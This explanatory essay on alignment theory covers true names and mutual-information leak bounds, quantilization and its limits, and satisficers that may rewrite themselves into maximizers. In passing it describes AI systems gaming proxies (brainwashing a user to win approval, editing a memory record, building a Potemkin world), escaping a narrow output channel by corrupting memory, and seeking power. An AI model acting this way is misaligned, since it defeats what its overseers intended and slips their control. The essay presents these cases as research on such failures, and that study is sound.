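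Statisticians can deal with this when the signals are simple. With 1,000 samples of two unrelated four-level signals, the naive estimate of mutual information averages about 0.0065 bits, though the true value is zero. *Estimating mutual information and multi--information in large networks*, which studies gene activity, checks its method on shuffled data. Shuffling destroys any real relationship, so a sound method should give zero within its error bars. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) works out how many samples it takes to tell independent signals from signals that are at least ε from independence. For two signals with k levels each and a small ε, the number grows as k/ε². With four levels and an ε of 0.01, that is some multiple of 40,000 samples, which is easy to collect.

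Estimating mutual information from recordings is hopeless for long keys. Suppose a device uses a fresh 256-bit key each time and broadcasts a scrambled copy, always with the same scramble. No key will repeat in a million recordings, so someone who does not know the scramble sees a million pairs of key and broadcast that look unrelated, just as they would if the device broadcast pure noise. The true mutual information is 256 bits for the scrambled copy and zero for noise.

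*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a related limit on any method that produces a reliable minimum for mutual information from N samples, whatever the distribution. With high probability, that minimum will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a million samples, this is 47 bits, so even if such a method found signs of a much larger leak, it could not certify most of it.

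Wentworth replied that engineers can design a system instead of having to measure an arbitrary one. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, but programmers often write loops that certainly stop. Similarly, engineers can build two components that share almost no mutual information, even though mutual information is hard to compute in general. The critic answered that engineers know a physical device only through a finite number of observations. A third reader pointed out that engineers do know a good deal about how hardware works, and that a thick enough lead wall reduces the leak to zero within some tolerance, at least if nobody intelligent and resourceful is trying to get through.

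A tolerance is good enough here because a small amount of mutual information can help the eavesdropper only a little. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a leak of 0.0001 bits improves the eavesdropper's chance of guessing right by at most about 0.6 percentage points, whatever method the eavesdropper uses. Low correlation gives no such guarantee, since in the four-voltage example the eavesdropper learned a whole bit even though the correlation was exactly zero. The tolerance has to account for repetition, because a million leaks of that size about the same key could add up to 100 bits.

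So Wentworth's answer meets the objection for equipment whose designers understand how it works, but it is less convincing for trained neural networks. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes these networks as opaque and too large for anyone to understand by looking at the numbers. Someone who wants to show that such a network does not leak, or lacks some other property, is often closer to the position of the critic with a finite sample.

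### A key hidden in two signals

Another reader called the example "flat out wrong" for a different reason. A leak can have zero mutual information with a key and still help to reveal it. For example, the leak and the device's power reading could each be 0 or 1 at random, independently, and the key could be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match.

| Leak | Power reading | Key |
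|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has probability 1/4. Whether the leak is 0 or 1, the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mutual information between the leak and the key is zero. The same is true of the power reading and the key. But an eavesdropper who has both the leak and the power reading knows the key exactly, so together they carry one bit of information about it.

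Wentworth's point about approximation does not help here, because the leak's mutual information with the key is already exactly zero. The engineers should instead apply the same formula to more variables, requiring zero mutual information between the key and everything the eavesdropper can observe, taken together. In the table that quantity is 1 bit, so the design fails the test, as it should. The one-time pad, an encryption method Wentworth cites as another success, has the same structure. An encrypted message is the XOR of the message and a random key, so it reveals nothing about the message by itself, but someone who also has the key can recover all of it.

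The formula survives optimization, but the engineers must still list what the eavesdropper can observe, and they may not think of the casing's vibrations or magnetic coupling between two parts. One reader distinguished between designers overlooking a channel and designers knowing about a channel but overlooking a way to exploit it. A true name removes only the second risk, though it can help with the first by giving the designers something definite to check in every component. If the device leaks despite a valid proof, they also know that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

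If an optimizer can go around the assumptions behind a true name, the true name won't make a system proof against unlimited optimization, and the radio example gives less support to Wentworth's larger claim. A reader sympathetic to Wentworth argued that alignment should not need that much, because the plan is to build an AI that works to keep the plan on course, rather than to contain a hostile one that probes every flaw. The critic fairly replied that the radio example is a case of containing an adversary. The example shows that an exact target can hold up under attack, but it is a weak model for giving an AI a good goal.

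Mutual information can also be too strict. A file and its cryptographic hash (a short scrambled fingerprint) share a lot of mutual information, but with limited computing power nobody can recover an unpredictable file from its hash. Most everyday encryption relies on the same kind of difficulty. Requiring low mutual information would therefore rule out many designs that are safe in practice, but for a security requirement this is better than missing unsafe ones.

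### How to recognize a true name

Mutual information works well as a definition of "no leak" but poorly as a definition of "useful information". One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a number between 1 and 10. Learning whether it is odd gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above five. If the right decision depends on the size of the number, only the second fact is of much use. Someone who chose sensors by how many bits they supply could therefore end up with useless ones. A formula is a true name for a particular concept, and evidence that it works for that concept doesn't show that it works for a related one.

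Wentworth's main test is whether people can prove, and confirm by experiment, that anything satisfying the formula has the other properties they expect of the concept. For example, if the radio contains no information about the key, nobody should be able to learn the key from the radio. This implication is a theorem when information is measured by mutual information, but it is false when information is measured by correlation.

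A second sign is that the intuitive reasons for a formula rule out any other. Wentworth, crediting the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, compares the reasons to equations and the formula to their solution. Correlation is usually justified by properties such as being zero when two quantities are independent. But the correlation between e^X and e^Y is also zero then and would serve just as well, so these equations have many solutions. Shannon justified mutual information by counting the bits that a sender saves when the receiver already knows Y, which determines the formula. When several formulas fit equally well, there is little reason to expect the chosen one to have any properties beyond those used to choose it.

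True names also tend to turn up in unexpected places. Mutual information determines the highest rate at which anyone can send messages reliably through a noisy channel. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a simpler example. One reader suspected that it was an arbitrary choice, popular because it is easy to calculate, and that the average absolute distance would work as well. Others replied that only variance determines how widely the sum of many independent quantities spreads. Suppose one gamble pays +1 or −1 with equal chances, and another pays nothing three times in four and otherwise +4 or −4, also with equal chances. The average distance from the mean is 1 for both, but the variances are 1 and 4, so the total from 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 10 for the first gamble and 20 for the second.

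In physics, the evidence that concepts are right is more often a simple relationship between them. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of Newton, who had to work out force, mass and acceleration together and could tell that they were the right concepts because F = ma held between them. Theorems about a wrong concept need many assumptions and prove little. Wentworth suspects that *modularity*, the tendency of organisms and neural networks to divide into fairly separate parts, has this problem. Researchers usually measure it by counting connections in a graph, which Wentworth considers serviceable but hacky. Wentworth thinks the right measure would describe how information flows between the parts.

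A candidate can also fail after years of apparent success. The maximizer seemed to be the true name of a rational agent because well-known *coherence theorems* are supposed to prove that any system from which nobody can extract free money must behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score. Wentworth explains in the interview that ideal financial markets are a counterexample. Suppose a market's traders begin with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and later hold 150 of each. The price at which they will then swap one for the other depends on which trades they made along the way, because some trades leave more wealth with people who favour Apple. No single score can describe that market, although nobody can extract free money from it. The theorems tacitly assume that preferences do not depend on history.

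No formal test settles whether something is a true name. When a reader objected that "precise" was the wrong word for what matters, Wentworth changed it to "robust". He also agreed that surviving optimization may be enough to make something a true name without being the definition of one. In practice, the case for a true name rests on a proof and on the truth of the proof's assumptions, and the maximizer shows that an assumption can go unnoticed for a long time.

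### Names and pointers

People can sometimes get what they value without writing down a formula for it. A formula for the value of a nail would have to cover its length, its steel and what the buyer is building. No one has such a formula, but hardware shops sell good nails, and Wentworth credits competitive markets and reputation for this. Buyers stop buying bad nails, makers with a bad reputation lose business, and the nails that remain are worth having. Wentworth calls such a system a *pointer* to the value of nails. A pointer exactly describes a process that produces the right answer, whereas a name would be a formula that takes any nail and returns its worth.

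One reader objected that a factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only in ordinary conditions, and not if the owner is too clever or the buyers too irrational. Wentworth replied that the pointer is the whole system of competition and reputation, not the revenue of one factory. Economists have a mathematical theory of efficient markets, so they can list the conditions under which the system fails, including when a clever owner gets around the market. This is an advantage over the Soviet planners' targets, which came with no such list, but somebody still has to prevent those conditions.

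A pointer must survive optimization just as a name must. Suppose an AI's goal is whatever a person will approve of afterwards. As another reader noted, the AI could then succeed by brainwashing the person. Arbital's AI that defines human values by a fact about brains goes wrong in a similar way. The uniform bound requires U to stay close to V even for options that interfere with what U points to. Those options include forging reviews in the case of nails, and every means of changing someone's mind in the case of people.

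### What would alignment need to name?

*Why Agent Foundations?* starts from a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and an AI is trained to seek the good ones. Wentworth sees two ways for this to fail. The first is that people make mistakes when labeling, so the AI learns to produce things that look good to them. Under strong optimization, this leads to something like a Potemkin village, a world designed to look wonderful that isn't. Preventing this would require a true name for human values, for a pointer to them, or for a substitute such as "do what I mean" or *corrigibility* (roughly, an AI's willingness to accept correction). Researchers disagree about whether any of these has a true name.

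The second failure can happen even if every label is right. Evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented condoms, because what they pursue only happened to coincide with having children in the past. A trained AI could likewise end up with a goal that matched the labels in training but differs from them elsewhere. A true name for "goal" and for "optimizer" would help here, because people could then look inside the trained system and check whether it contains an optimizer with the wrong goal. This would not require anyone to define human values.

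Either search soon leads to more basic concepts, and Wentworth's list includes optimization, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals. An exchange in the comments gives an example in which Alice wants an apple. A programmer who tries to write this down might say that Alice accepts any trade that gets her the apple, other things being equal, and so give her a function that scores outcomes. But Alice has no direct access to outcomes, only to a model of the world built from her senses, so the function's inputs must be variables in that model. The programmer then has to explain what makes one of those variables stand for an actual apple and not just for a pattern of sensations.

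One reader found this pedantic, since a program could contain an apple object with an "owner" field, and Alice could prefer that the field be set to "Alice". That works in a simulation, where owning the apple just means having your name in the field. In the real world, the field would be a record in Alice's memory, and the easiest way to satisfy her preference might be to edit that record.

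## What does quantilization guarantee?

A quantilizer's proxy can be inaccurate in places, as long as its errors are small on average across ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Given a base distribution B, a proxy U and a fraction q, a q-quantilizer chooses an action in four steps.

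1. List the possible actions with their probabilities under B.
2. Work out the expected U of each action and rank the actions from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
4. Pick at random among the actions counted so far, giving each one its base probability divided by q.

If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts.

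Suppose an AI advises a shop. B describes what the shop's manager would do without help, and U is the expected profit in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | U | Base probability | 50% quantilizer | 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 10 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Longer hours | 8 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| A sale | 5 | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| No change | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The manager's own choices average 4.05 on U. The 50 percent quantilizer averages 6.1, and the 10 percent quantilizer averages 9. A maximizer always picks the new supplier and scores 10. At q = 100 percent, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

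MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer. Giving people some other fatal illness would lower cancer rates, and a carelessly specified U might reward doing so. But people rarely choose such plans, so a quantilizer with a human base distribution would rarely choose one either.

### A limit on hidden costs

Let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action a, meaning the harm that U leaves out, so that V = U − c. Assume for now that c is never negative, so an action can be worse than its U value indicates but not better. Nobody has to know what c is. Let k be the average of c over the base distribution, which is the average hidden harm of ordinary behaviour.

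By step 4, a quantilizer picks any action with probability at most B(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ k/q

On average, a 10 percent quantilizer does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as the base distribution, and a 1 percent quantilizer does at most 100 times as much.

For example, suppose one action has a base probability of one in a million and a hidden cost of 10,000, and no other action has a hidden cost. The base distribution's average hidden cost is then 0.01. In the worst case, the disastrous action also has the highest U, which gives these figures.

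| Agent | Chance of the disaster | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% quantilizer | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 10,000 |

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is probably safe even though nobody has inspected it.

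Taylor also proved that no other kind of strategy gets a better guarantee. Any strategy S has an action that it over-represents most, where the ratio S(a)/B(a) reaches its highest value, t. Since nobody knows where the hidden cost is, all of it could be on that action. The base distribution's average cost would still be k, but S's would be t times k. A strategy's worst case therefore depends only on its largest ratio. If S ever picks an action that the base distribution never would, the ratio and the possible harm are both infinite.

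This rules out some natural alternatives. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent that adds a bonus for human-like behaviour to U and then maximizes the total still chooses a single action. If there are a million equally likely actions, its ratio is a million, however large the bonus.

A limit on KL divergence does not help much either, because KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base distribution's, while the worst case depends on the largest ratio. Suppose an agent copies the base distribution 99 percent of the time and otherwise takes the one-in-a-million disastrous action. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.12 bits, against 6.6 bits for a 1 percent quantilizer, but its average hidden cost is about 100, against at most 1 for the quantilizer.

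Taylor also shows that, among strategies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer scores highest on U. If no action may have more than 1/q times its base probability, a quantilizer gets the most U possible by giving the best action as much probability as the rule allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

These results mean that a quantilizer's true value averages at least its average U minus k/q, and that no other method can guarantee more. The conditions for this guarantee are much easier to meet than those for the one Wentworth's argument gives a maximizer, which limits the loss to twice the *largest* error anywhere. For the earlier proxy with one fault in a thousand, k is 0.1. The top 1 percent of options average 12.43 on U, and k/q is 10, so the guaranteed average is 2.43, which is also the true average.

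In this example, a quantilizer that discarded the top 0.1 percent of the ranking, where the faults are, and picked from the next 1 percent would raise average V to 2.66. But the designers would have to know that the faults are concentrated at the top. If the faults could be anywhere, the options just below the top are no safer than the ones at the top, and skipping the top only gives up U.

### How small should q be?

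Lowering q raises average U, but it also raises the possible hidden cost k/q. k is like a fixed fee that the chosen actions share, so a larger group spreads it more thinly. Adding another action therefore raises the guarantee as long as that action's U is higher than the guarantee without it. The table gives the shop's guarantee at different values of k, in thousands of dollars.

| Average hidden cost of the manager's choices (k) | q = 5% | q = 15% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
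|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **9.8** | 8.6 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | **7.3** | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | −10 | 2.0 | **4.1** | 3.1 |
| 3 | −50 | −11.3 | 0.1 | **1.1** |

The best q also depends on how fast U rises towards the top. If the new supplier were worth 30 instead of 10, the best q at k = 1 would fall from 50 percent to 5 percent, with a guarantee of 10. If all the plans had the same U, selecting among them would gain nothing, and imitation would be best at any k.

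The same thing happens when there are very many actions. If U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and k is 0.01, the best q is about 2.6 percent. With a standard deviation of 10 it is about 0.3 percent, and with 0.01 it is 82 percent, which is close to plain imitation. Letting q shrink towards zero is never best in this setting, because each halving of q doubles k/q, and the expected U cannot keep growing that fast unless the average of U over the base distribution is infinite.

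All this assumes that someone knows k, which depends on the part of V that nobody wrote down. *Embedded Agency* raises this concern, describing the choice of how hard to select as a knob that seems to improve performance while it adds risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The one-in-a-thousand proxy behaves this way, because average U keeps rising while average V collapses.

### When actions can be better than they look

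The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever losses. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford University, examined what happens without it. In Carey's *robust reward problem*, an agent knows the proxy U and has a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The true value is U plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The agent knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. The agent looks for the strategy with the best worst case.

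| Possible hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilizer | Its average U, minus k/q |
| Gains of any size, losses up to L | Maximizer or imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee | Highest U minus L, or average U of the demonstrations minus k |
| Gains and losses of any size | Imitator | Average U of the demonstrations minus k |

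Only the top row is Taylor's case. In the middle row, a maximizer can lose at most L, so it may as well take the highest U. A quantilizer gives up some U without reducing the worst-case loss. For example, the shop's 50 percent quantilizer never chooses "no change". In the worst case, every other plan has a hidden loss of L, and "no change" has a hidden gain big enough to offset those losses in the manager's average. The quantilizer then gets 6.1 − L, while the maximizer gets 10 − L. Imitation has a better guarantee than maximizing if L is large. At L = 8, the maximizer is guaranteed only 2 and the imitator about 4.

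If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, any departure from the demonstrations is risky. Suppose the demonstrator chooses equally often between actions A and B, while the agent chooses A 51 percent of the time. If A has a hidden loss of a million and B a hidden gain of a million, the demonstrator breaks even on average and the agent loses 20,000. Larger hidden effects increase this average loss without limit.

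Even small hidden gains greatly weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden losses in the average. Carey extends Taylor's bound to the case where an action can be better than it looks by at most g, and the maximum loss grows from k/q to k/q + g(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.01, g = 1 and q = 1 percent, the bound rises from 1 to 100. For example, if 99 percent of ordinary actions are secretly worth 1 more than they seem and the remaining 1 percent are secretly worth 100 less, the demonstrations lose only 0.01 on average, but a quantilizer that selects exactly that 1 percent loses 100.

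MIRI's announcement mentions the related weakness that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If small everyday choices have large effects in the distant future, some good and some bad, these effects average out over people's behaviour, but a quantilizer might keep the bad ones and lose the good ones.

Which row applies depends on the task. For an AI with wide freedom to act in the world, it is hard to rule out large hidden effects in either direction, so the bottom row seems to apply. The losses-only row is more plausible for a narrow job where people can say roughly what success is worth and worry mostly about side effects. Carey's theorems concern the worst case, though, and in Carey's experiments quantilizers beat maximizers even on tasks where the theory gave no guarantee.

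### Where does the base distribution come from?

The bound k/q is a multiple of the harm that ordinary behaviour does, so a bad base distribution gives a weak guarantee. It can also make a quantilizer useless. If the base distribution for a coffee-making robot is random motor commands, almost every action leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and q has to be tiny for it to make any coffee. If the base distribution instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 25 percent quantilizer can do better than they do.

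Random behaviour is not particularly safe either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies when agents tend to gain and keep power, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. For most goals, the decision rules it covers are more likely to end up where many options remain open, and staying in power usually keeps options open. With a uniform distribution, an AI could also multiply a dangerous plan's share of the list by writing thousands of trivial variations on it. This would not work if B describes what people would do, because rewording a plan does not make people more likely to choose it.

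Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the base distribution, but it has problems too. A very good model of one person might be 99 percent certain what that person will do next, which leaves almost nothing to select from, and the remaining 1 percent could be mostly slips. One suggested solution is to model the thoughts a person might start from instead of their final decisions, because people fail to choose many good plans only because the plans never came to mind.

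A moderate q is easy to achieve given a base distribution B. To build a 1 percent quantilizer, one can draw 1,000 actions from B, score them with U, and pick at random from the best 10. But each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, which reaches millions at 20 bits. Beyond that, the system would have to search for good actions instead of sampling them, and there is no obvious way to train it to do this, because the training signal would have to include the hidden cost. One proposal is a game in which one system chooses an action and another bets on whether the action came from the first system or from B. This penalizes actions that the first system takes much more often than B would.

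In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Quantilization*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, likewise describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Quantilization also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep quantilizing. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to do so when it modifies itself or builds other agents, although it will hand its decisions to a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

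### When nothing ordinary works

The inequality that limits harm also limits success. A quantilizer makes any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of achieving something, a 1 percent quantilizer has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance.

So a quantilizer suits tasks that people can already do occasionally, where the aim is to do them reliably or somewhat better, but not tasks far beyond human ability. If ordinary plans have a one-in-a-trillion chance of curing some disease, q must be about a trillionth to make a cure likely. The bound on hidden cost is then a trillion times k, and the one-in-a-million disaster could become a certainty. No choice of q helps if the only actions that score well on U are harmful, because then the problem is the proxy itself.

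MIRI's announcement mentions a possible way to loosen this, which Taylor calls *targeted-impact* quantilization. The designers require the system to have a low impact only within a restricted domain they name. That could bring more of the benefits of maximizing, but the designers have to know which domain matters.

### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to one decision. Suppose a disaster takes six specific choices in a row, and ordinary behaviour makes each of them one time in ten. The base probability of the disaster is one in a million, as before. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately at 10 percent can make all six every time. In general, if an agent quantilizes T choices in sequence, a sequence of choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely, so the possible hidden harm grows by the same factor. Even at q = 50 percent, the factor for 20 choices is over a million.

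A trading example shows how individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. An AI buys or sells one share each minute, with equal base probabilities. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. The AI never more than doubles the base probability of either trade, but it could still write out a dangerous program, which random trading would practically never do.

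The story is contrived. Quantilizing each choice separately is fine if the hidden harms add up, because each choice does at most 1/q times its usual harm, and the same bound holds for the total. The danger is harm that depends on a combination of choices.

The safe alternative is to quantilize the whole sequence, treating each complete plan as one action. That restores the bound of k/q but makes the agent much less useful. Suppose each of 100 choices contributes an independent score from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each choice at 1 percent gives an average score of 2.67 per choice. Quantilizing complete sequences at 1 percent gives only 0.27 per choice, because the agent spreads 6.6 bits of selection over all 100.

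The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy found a middle way in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) and the earlier work it completes. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and in each state it collects a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative and depends only on the state. A *reference policy*, such as a human's way of doing the task, serves as the base distribution, and its average penalty is at most some number η. The question is how large the penalty could be, at worst, for an agent that departs from the reference policy.

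The answer depends on how much time the agent spends in each state, with later time counting for less. If a human driver spends 1 percent of the time on mountain roads and the agent spends 20 percent there, the penalty on mountain roads could make the agent's average 20 times the driver's. The guarantee for any policy is therefore

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the reference policy's)

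Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it maximizes this quantity. The ratio no longer grows with the number of choices. If the reference policy spends at least 1 percent of its time in every state, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however long the task lasts. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, so the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

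However, the list of states has to include everything the penalty depends on. In the trading example, a list of share prices would leave out the danger. If the states include the contents of the other computer's file, the random trader almost never reaches the dangerous state, so the formula puts a huge charge on reaching it. But somebody has to know about the file to include it. The method also requires a complete map of how actions lead from state to state, which people rarely have outside small problems.

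*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from faulty reward signals, in settings where the agent can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Its quantilizing agent uses a fixed threshold, and the paper leaves open how an agent could adjust it while learning.

### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits

A 2021 LessWrong post argues that quantilizers are nothing new. It claims that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has only n bits to specify its strategy. A quantilizer with a q of about one in a million would be equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can answer 20 yes-or-no questions. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it, so the post concludes that quantilizers are a failure.

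A quantilizer and a perfect optimizer limited to n bits can each match the other, given a few extra bits. If a strategy can be written in n bits and the base distribution consists of random strings of instructions, about one string in 2ⁿ begins with that strategy, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. In the other direction, if the optimizer chooses from a fixed list of strategies drawn from the base distribution, about one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so with slightly more than n bits it can almost certainly name one that is. With three extra bits, the chance that none of the strategies it can name is in the top 2⁻ⁿ is about 0.03 percent.

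The main reply is that the danger depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution is random strings of instructions, 20 bits of optimization might be enough to specify something clever and dangerous. But if it is a model that imitates people, a 25 percent quantilizer corresponds to a two-bit optimizer, which only chooses among four things a person might have done.

If an optimizer takes the best of N fresh samples from B, no action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under B, so the optimizer's hidden cost is at most N times k. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same cost bound as a 1 percent quantilizer, though it scores slightly lower (2.51 against 2.67 on a standard bell curve). The bound requires fresh samples because an optimizer that knows the list in advance always picks the same entry, and N no longer limits how much more likely that entry becomes.

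Another reader replied that two systems can perform equally well but work differently inside. A powerful optimizer behind a narrow channel has a reason to look for a way around it, such as corrupting the computer's memory, while a system that draws samples and ranks them may never look for one.

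## Why is satisficing not enough, and how else can an agent be made to optimize less?

A satisficer accepts any option that scores high enough, so it needs only a threshold, whereas a quantilizer needs a base distribution, which can be hard to get. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) traces satisficing to Herbert Simon, who formulated it as a theory of decision making under limited resources. The threshold sets how much the agent must achieve but doesn't limit how hard it may try, so satisficing doesn't ensure that an AI stops once the job is done, as it might seem to.

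### Why a threshold allows extreme plans

LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink, whose utility U is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add nothing to U, but the AI can never be completely sure that a car is pink, since its camera could be faulty or the paint could wash off. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected U than one with a 0.999 chance, so a maximizer always has a reason to do more. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, a maximizer will do that.

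A more careful design puts the threshold on *expected* U, so that the AI may carry out any plan with an expected U of at least 0.95. It then has no reason to raise expected U from 0.999 to 0.9999, because plans at both levels pass. But a plan to turn everything into pink cars passes too. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives the example of an AI that must have a 99.9 percent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would probably pass. The paper notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested satisficing as a design for AI, acknowledges this flaw.

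A satisficer's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass. If it draws plans at random from a base distribution and carries out the first one that passes, it picks each passing plan in proportion to its base probability. This makes it a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of draws that pass. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm therefore applies, but it is very loose if only one draw in a billion passes. A satisficer that finds plans in some other way, such as a powerful search that works backwards from the goal, has no such limit.

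### Why a satisficer might create a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may be about as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so putting a maximizer in charge gives at least as high an expected U unless other agents punish maximizers. A satisficer that has some strategy for meeting its threshold can therefore also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer. When the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier plan.

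The word "want" in the title overstates the argument, which shows only that a satisficer would accept being rewritten as a maximizer. A satisficer that already meets its threshold doesn't need the rewrite. When a reader raised this, Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might *not* meet the threshold. Another reader gave the example of a game show contestant with a target of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether the contestant gets eight paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers nine and then, if the contestant refuses, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expects exactly nine, so the contestant can meet its target in expectation only by becoming a maximizer.

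An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. That seems true when the target is near the limit of what is possible, as in the game show. With an easier target, many strategies meet it, so the rule for choosing among them matters again.

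Readers also disputed the definition. Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to the average number of paperclips, so it would accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, which averages ten. If it instead counted at most nine paperclips in any outcome and maximized the average, it would reject the gamble, but it would be a maximizer again, with the same reason as the car painter to keep seeking more certainty. Requiring that expected U never fall below the threshold later on doesn't help either. Armstrong points out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off so that it never receives bad news.

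A satisficer could cause trouble without changing its own code by building a separate maximizer to do the job, and that maximizer might carry on after the satisficer has finished. LessWrong's page adds that an agent could also move toward maximizing in many smaller steps, because at many points in its reasoning it could just as easily take the best option as a random good one.

### Reflective stability

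In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can modify itself or build a successor, it will only build one that thinks the same way in that respect. A satisficer is only *reflectively consistent*, a weaker property. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer. Reflective stability is not good in itself, since an agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that respect, but without it a limited agent's limits may not last. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski explains that researchers study this property partly because they expect powerful AI systems to gain access to their own source code or neural weights.

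LessWrong's page presents quantilizers as progress on this problem because a quantilizer is not indifferent between remaining a quantilizer and becoming a maximizer. MIRI adds the condition that the base distribution must give very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer. The table shows how much delegation to a maximizer the 1/q limit allows.

| How often ordinary behaviour hands the task to a maximizer | Most often a 10% quantilizer would | Most often a 1% quantilizer would |
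|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 time in 20 | 1 in 2 | Always |

A quantilizer may well reach these upper limits, because plans that use a maximizer will tend to score high on U and so rank near the top. If the base distribution imitates engineers who often give their work to powerful optimizing software, the guarantee offers almost no protection against delegation. The designers would have to recognize such actions and remove them from the base distribution.

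### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer accepts any option that meets its threshold, including the one that scores highest. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the SatisfIA project, which designs agents with an *aspiration*, a target value or range for the average result. *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* (2024) describes the basic algorithm. The agent first uses a world model, which predicts the consequences of each action, to calculate the lowest and highest average total it could still reach from each situation.

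For example, an agent can walk to a market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which gets it there in time two times out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Walking can therefore yield anything from 3 to 6 apples on average, and public transport anything from 2 to 4. If the agent's aspiration is an average of 3 apples, it can choose either route.

1. If it walks, its aspiration at the market is still 3, and it buys three apples.
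2. If it takes public transport, the aspiration of 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, so its new aspiration at the market is halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5.
3. Neither purchase gives 4.5, so it tosses a coin between an action that undershoots (three apples) and one that overshoots (six).

On public transport, the agent comes home with zero, three or six apples, each a third of the time, so it averages three, as required. Heitzig's project proves that the algorithm always meets the aspiration on average if the aspiration is achievable and the model predicts the world correctly.

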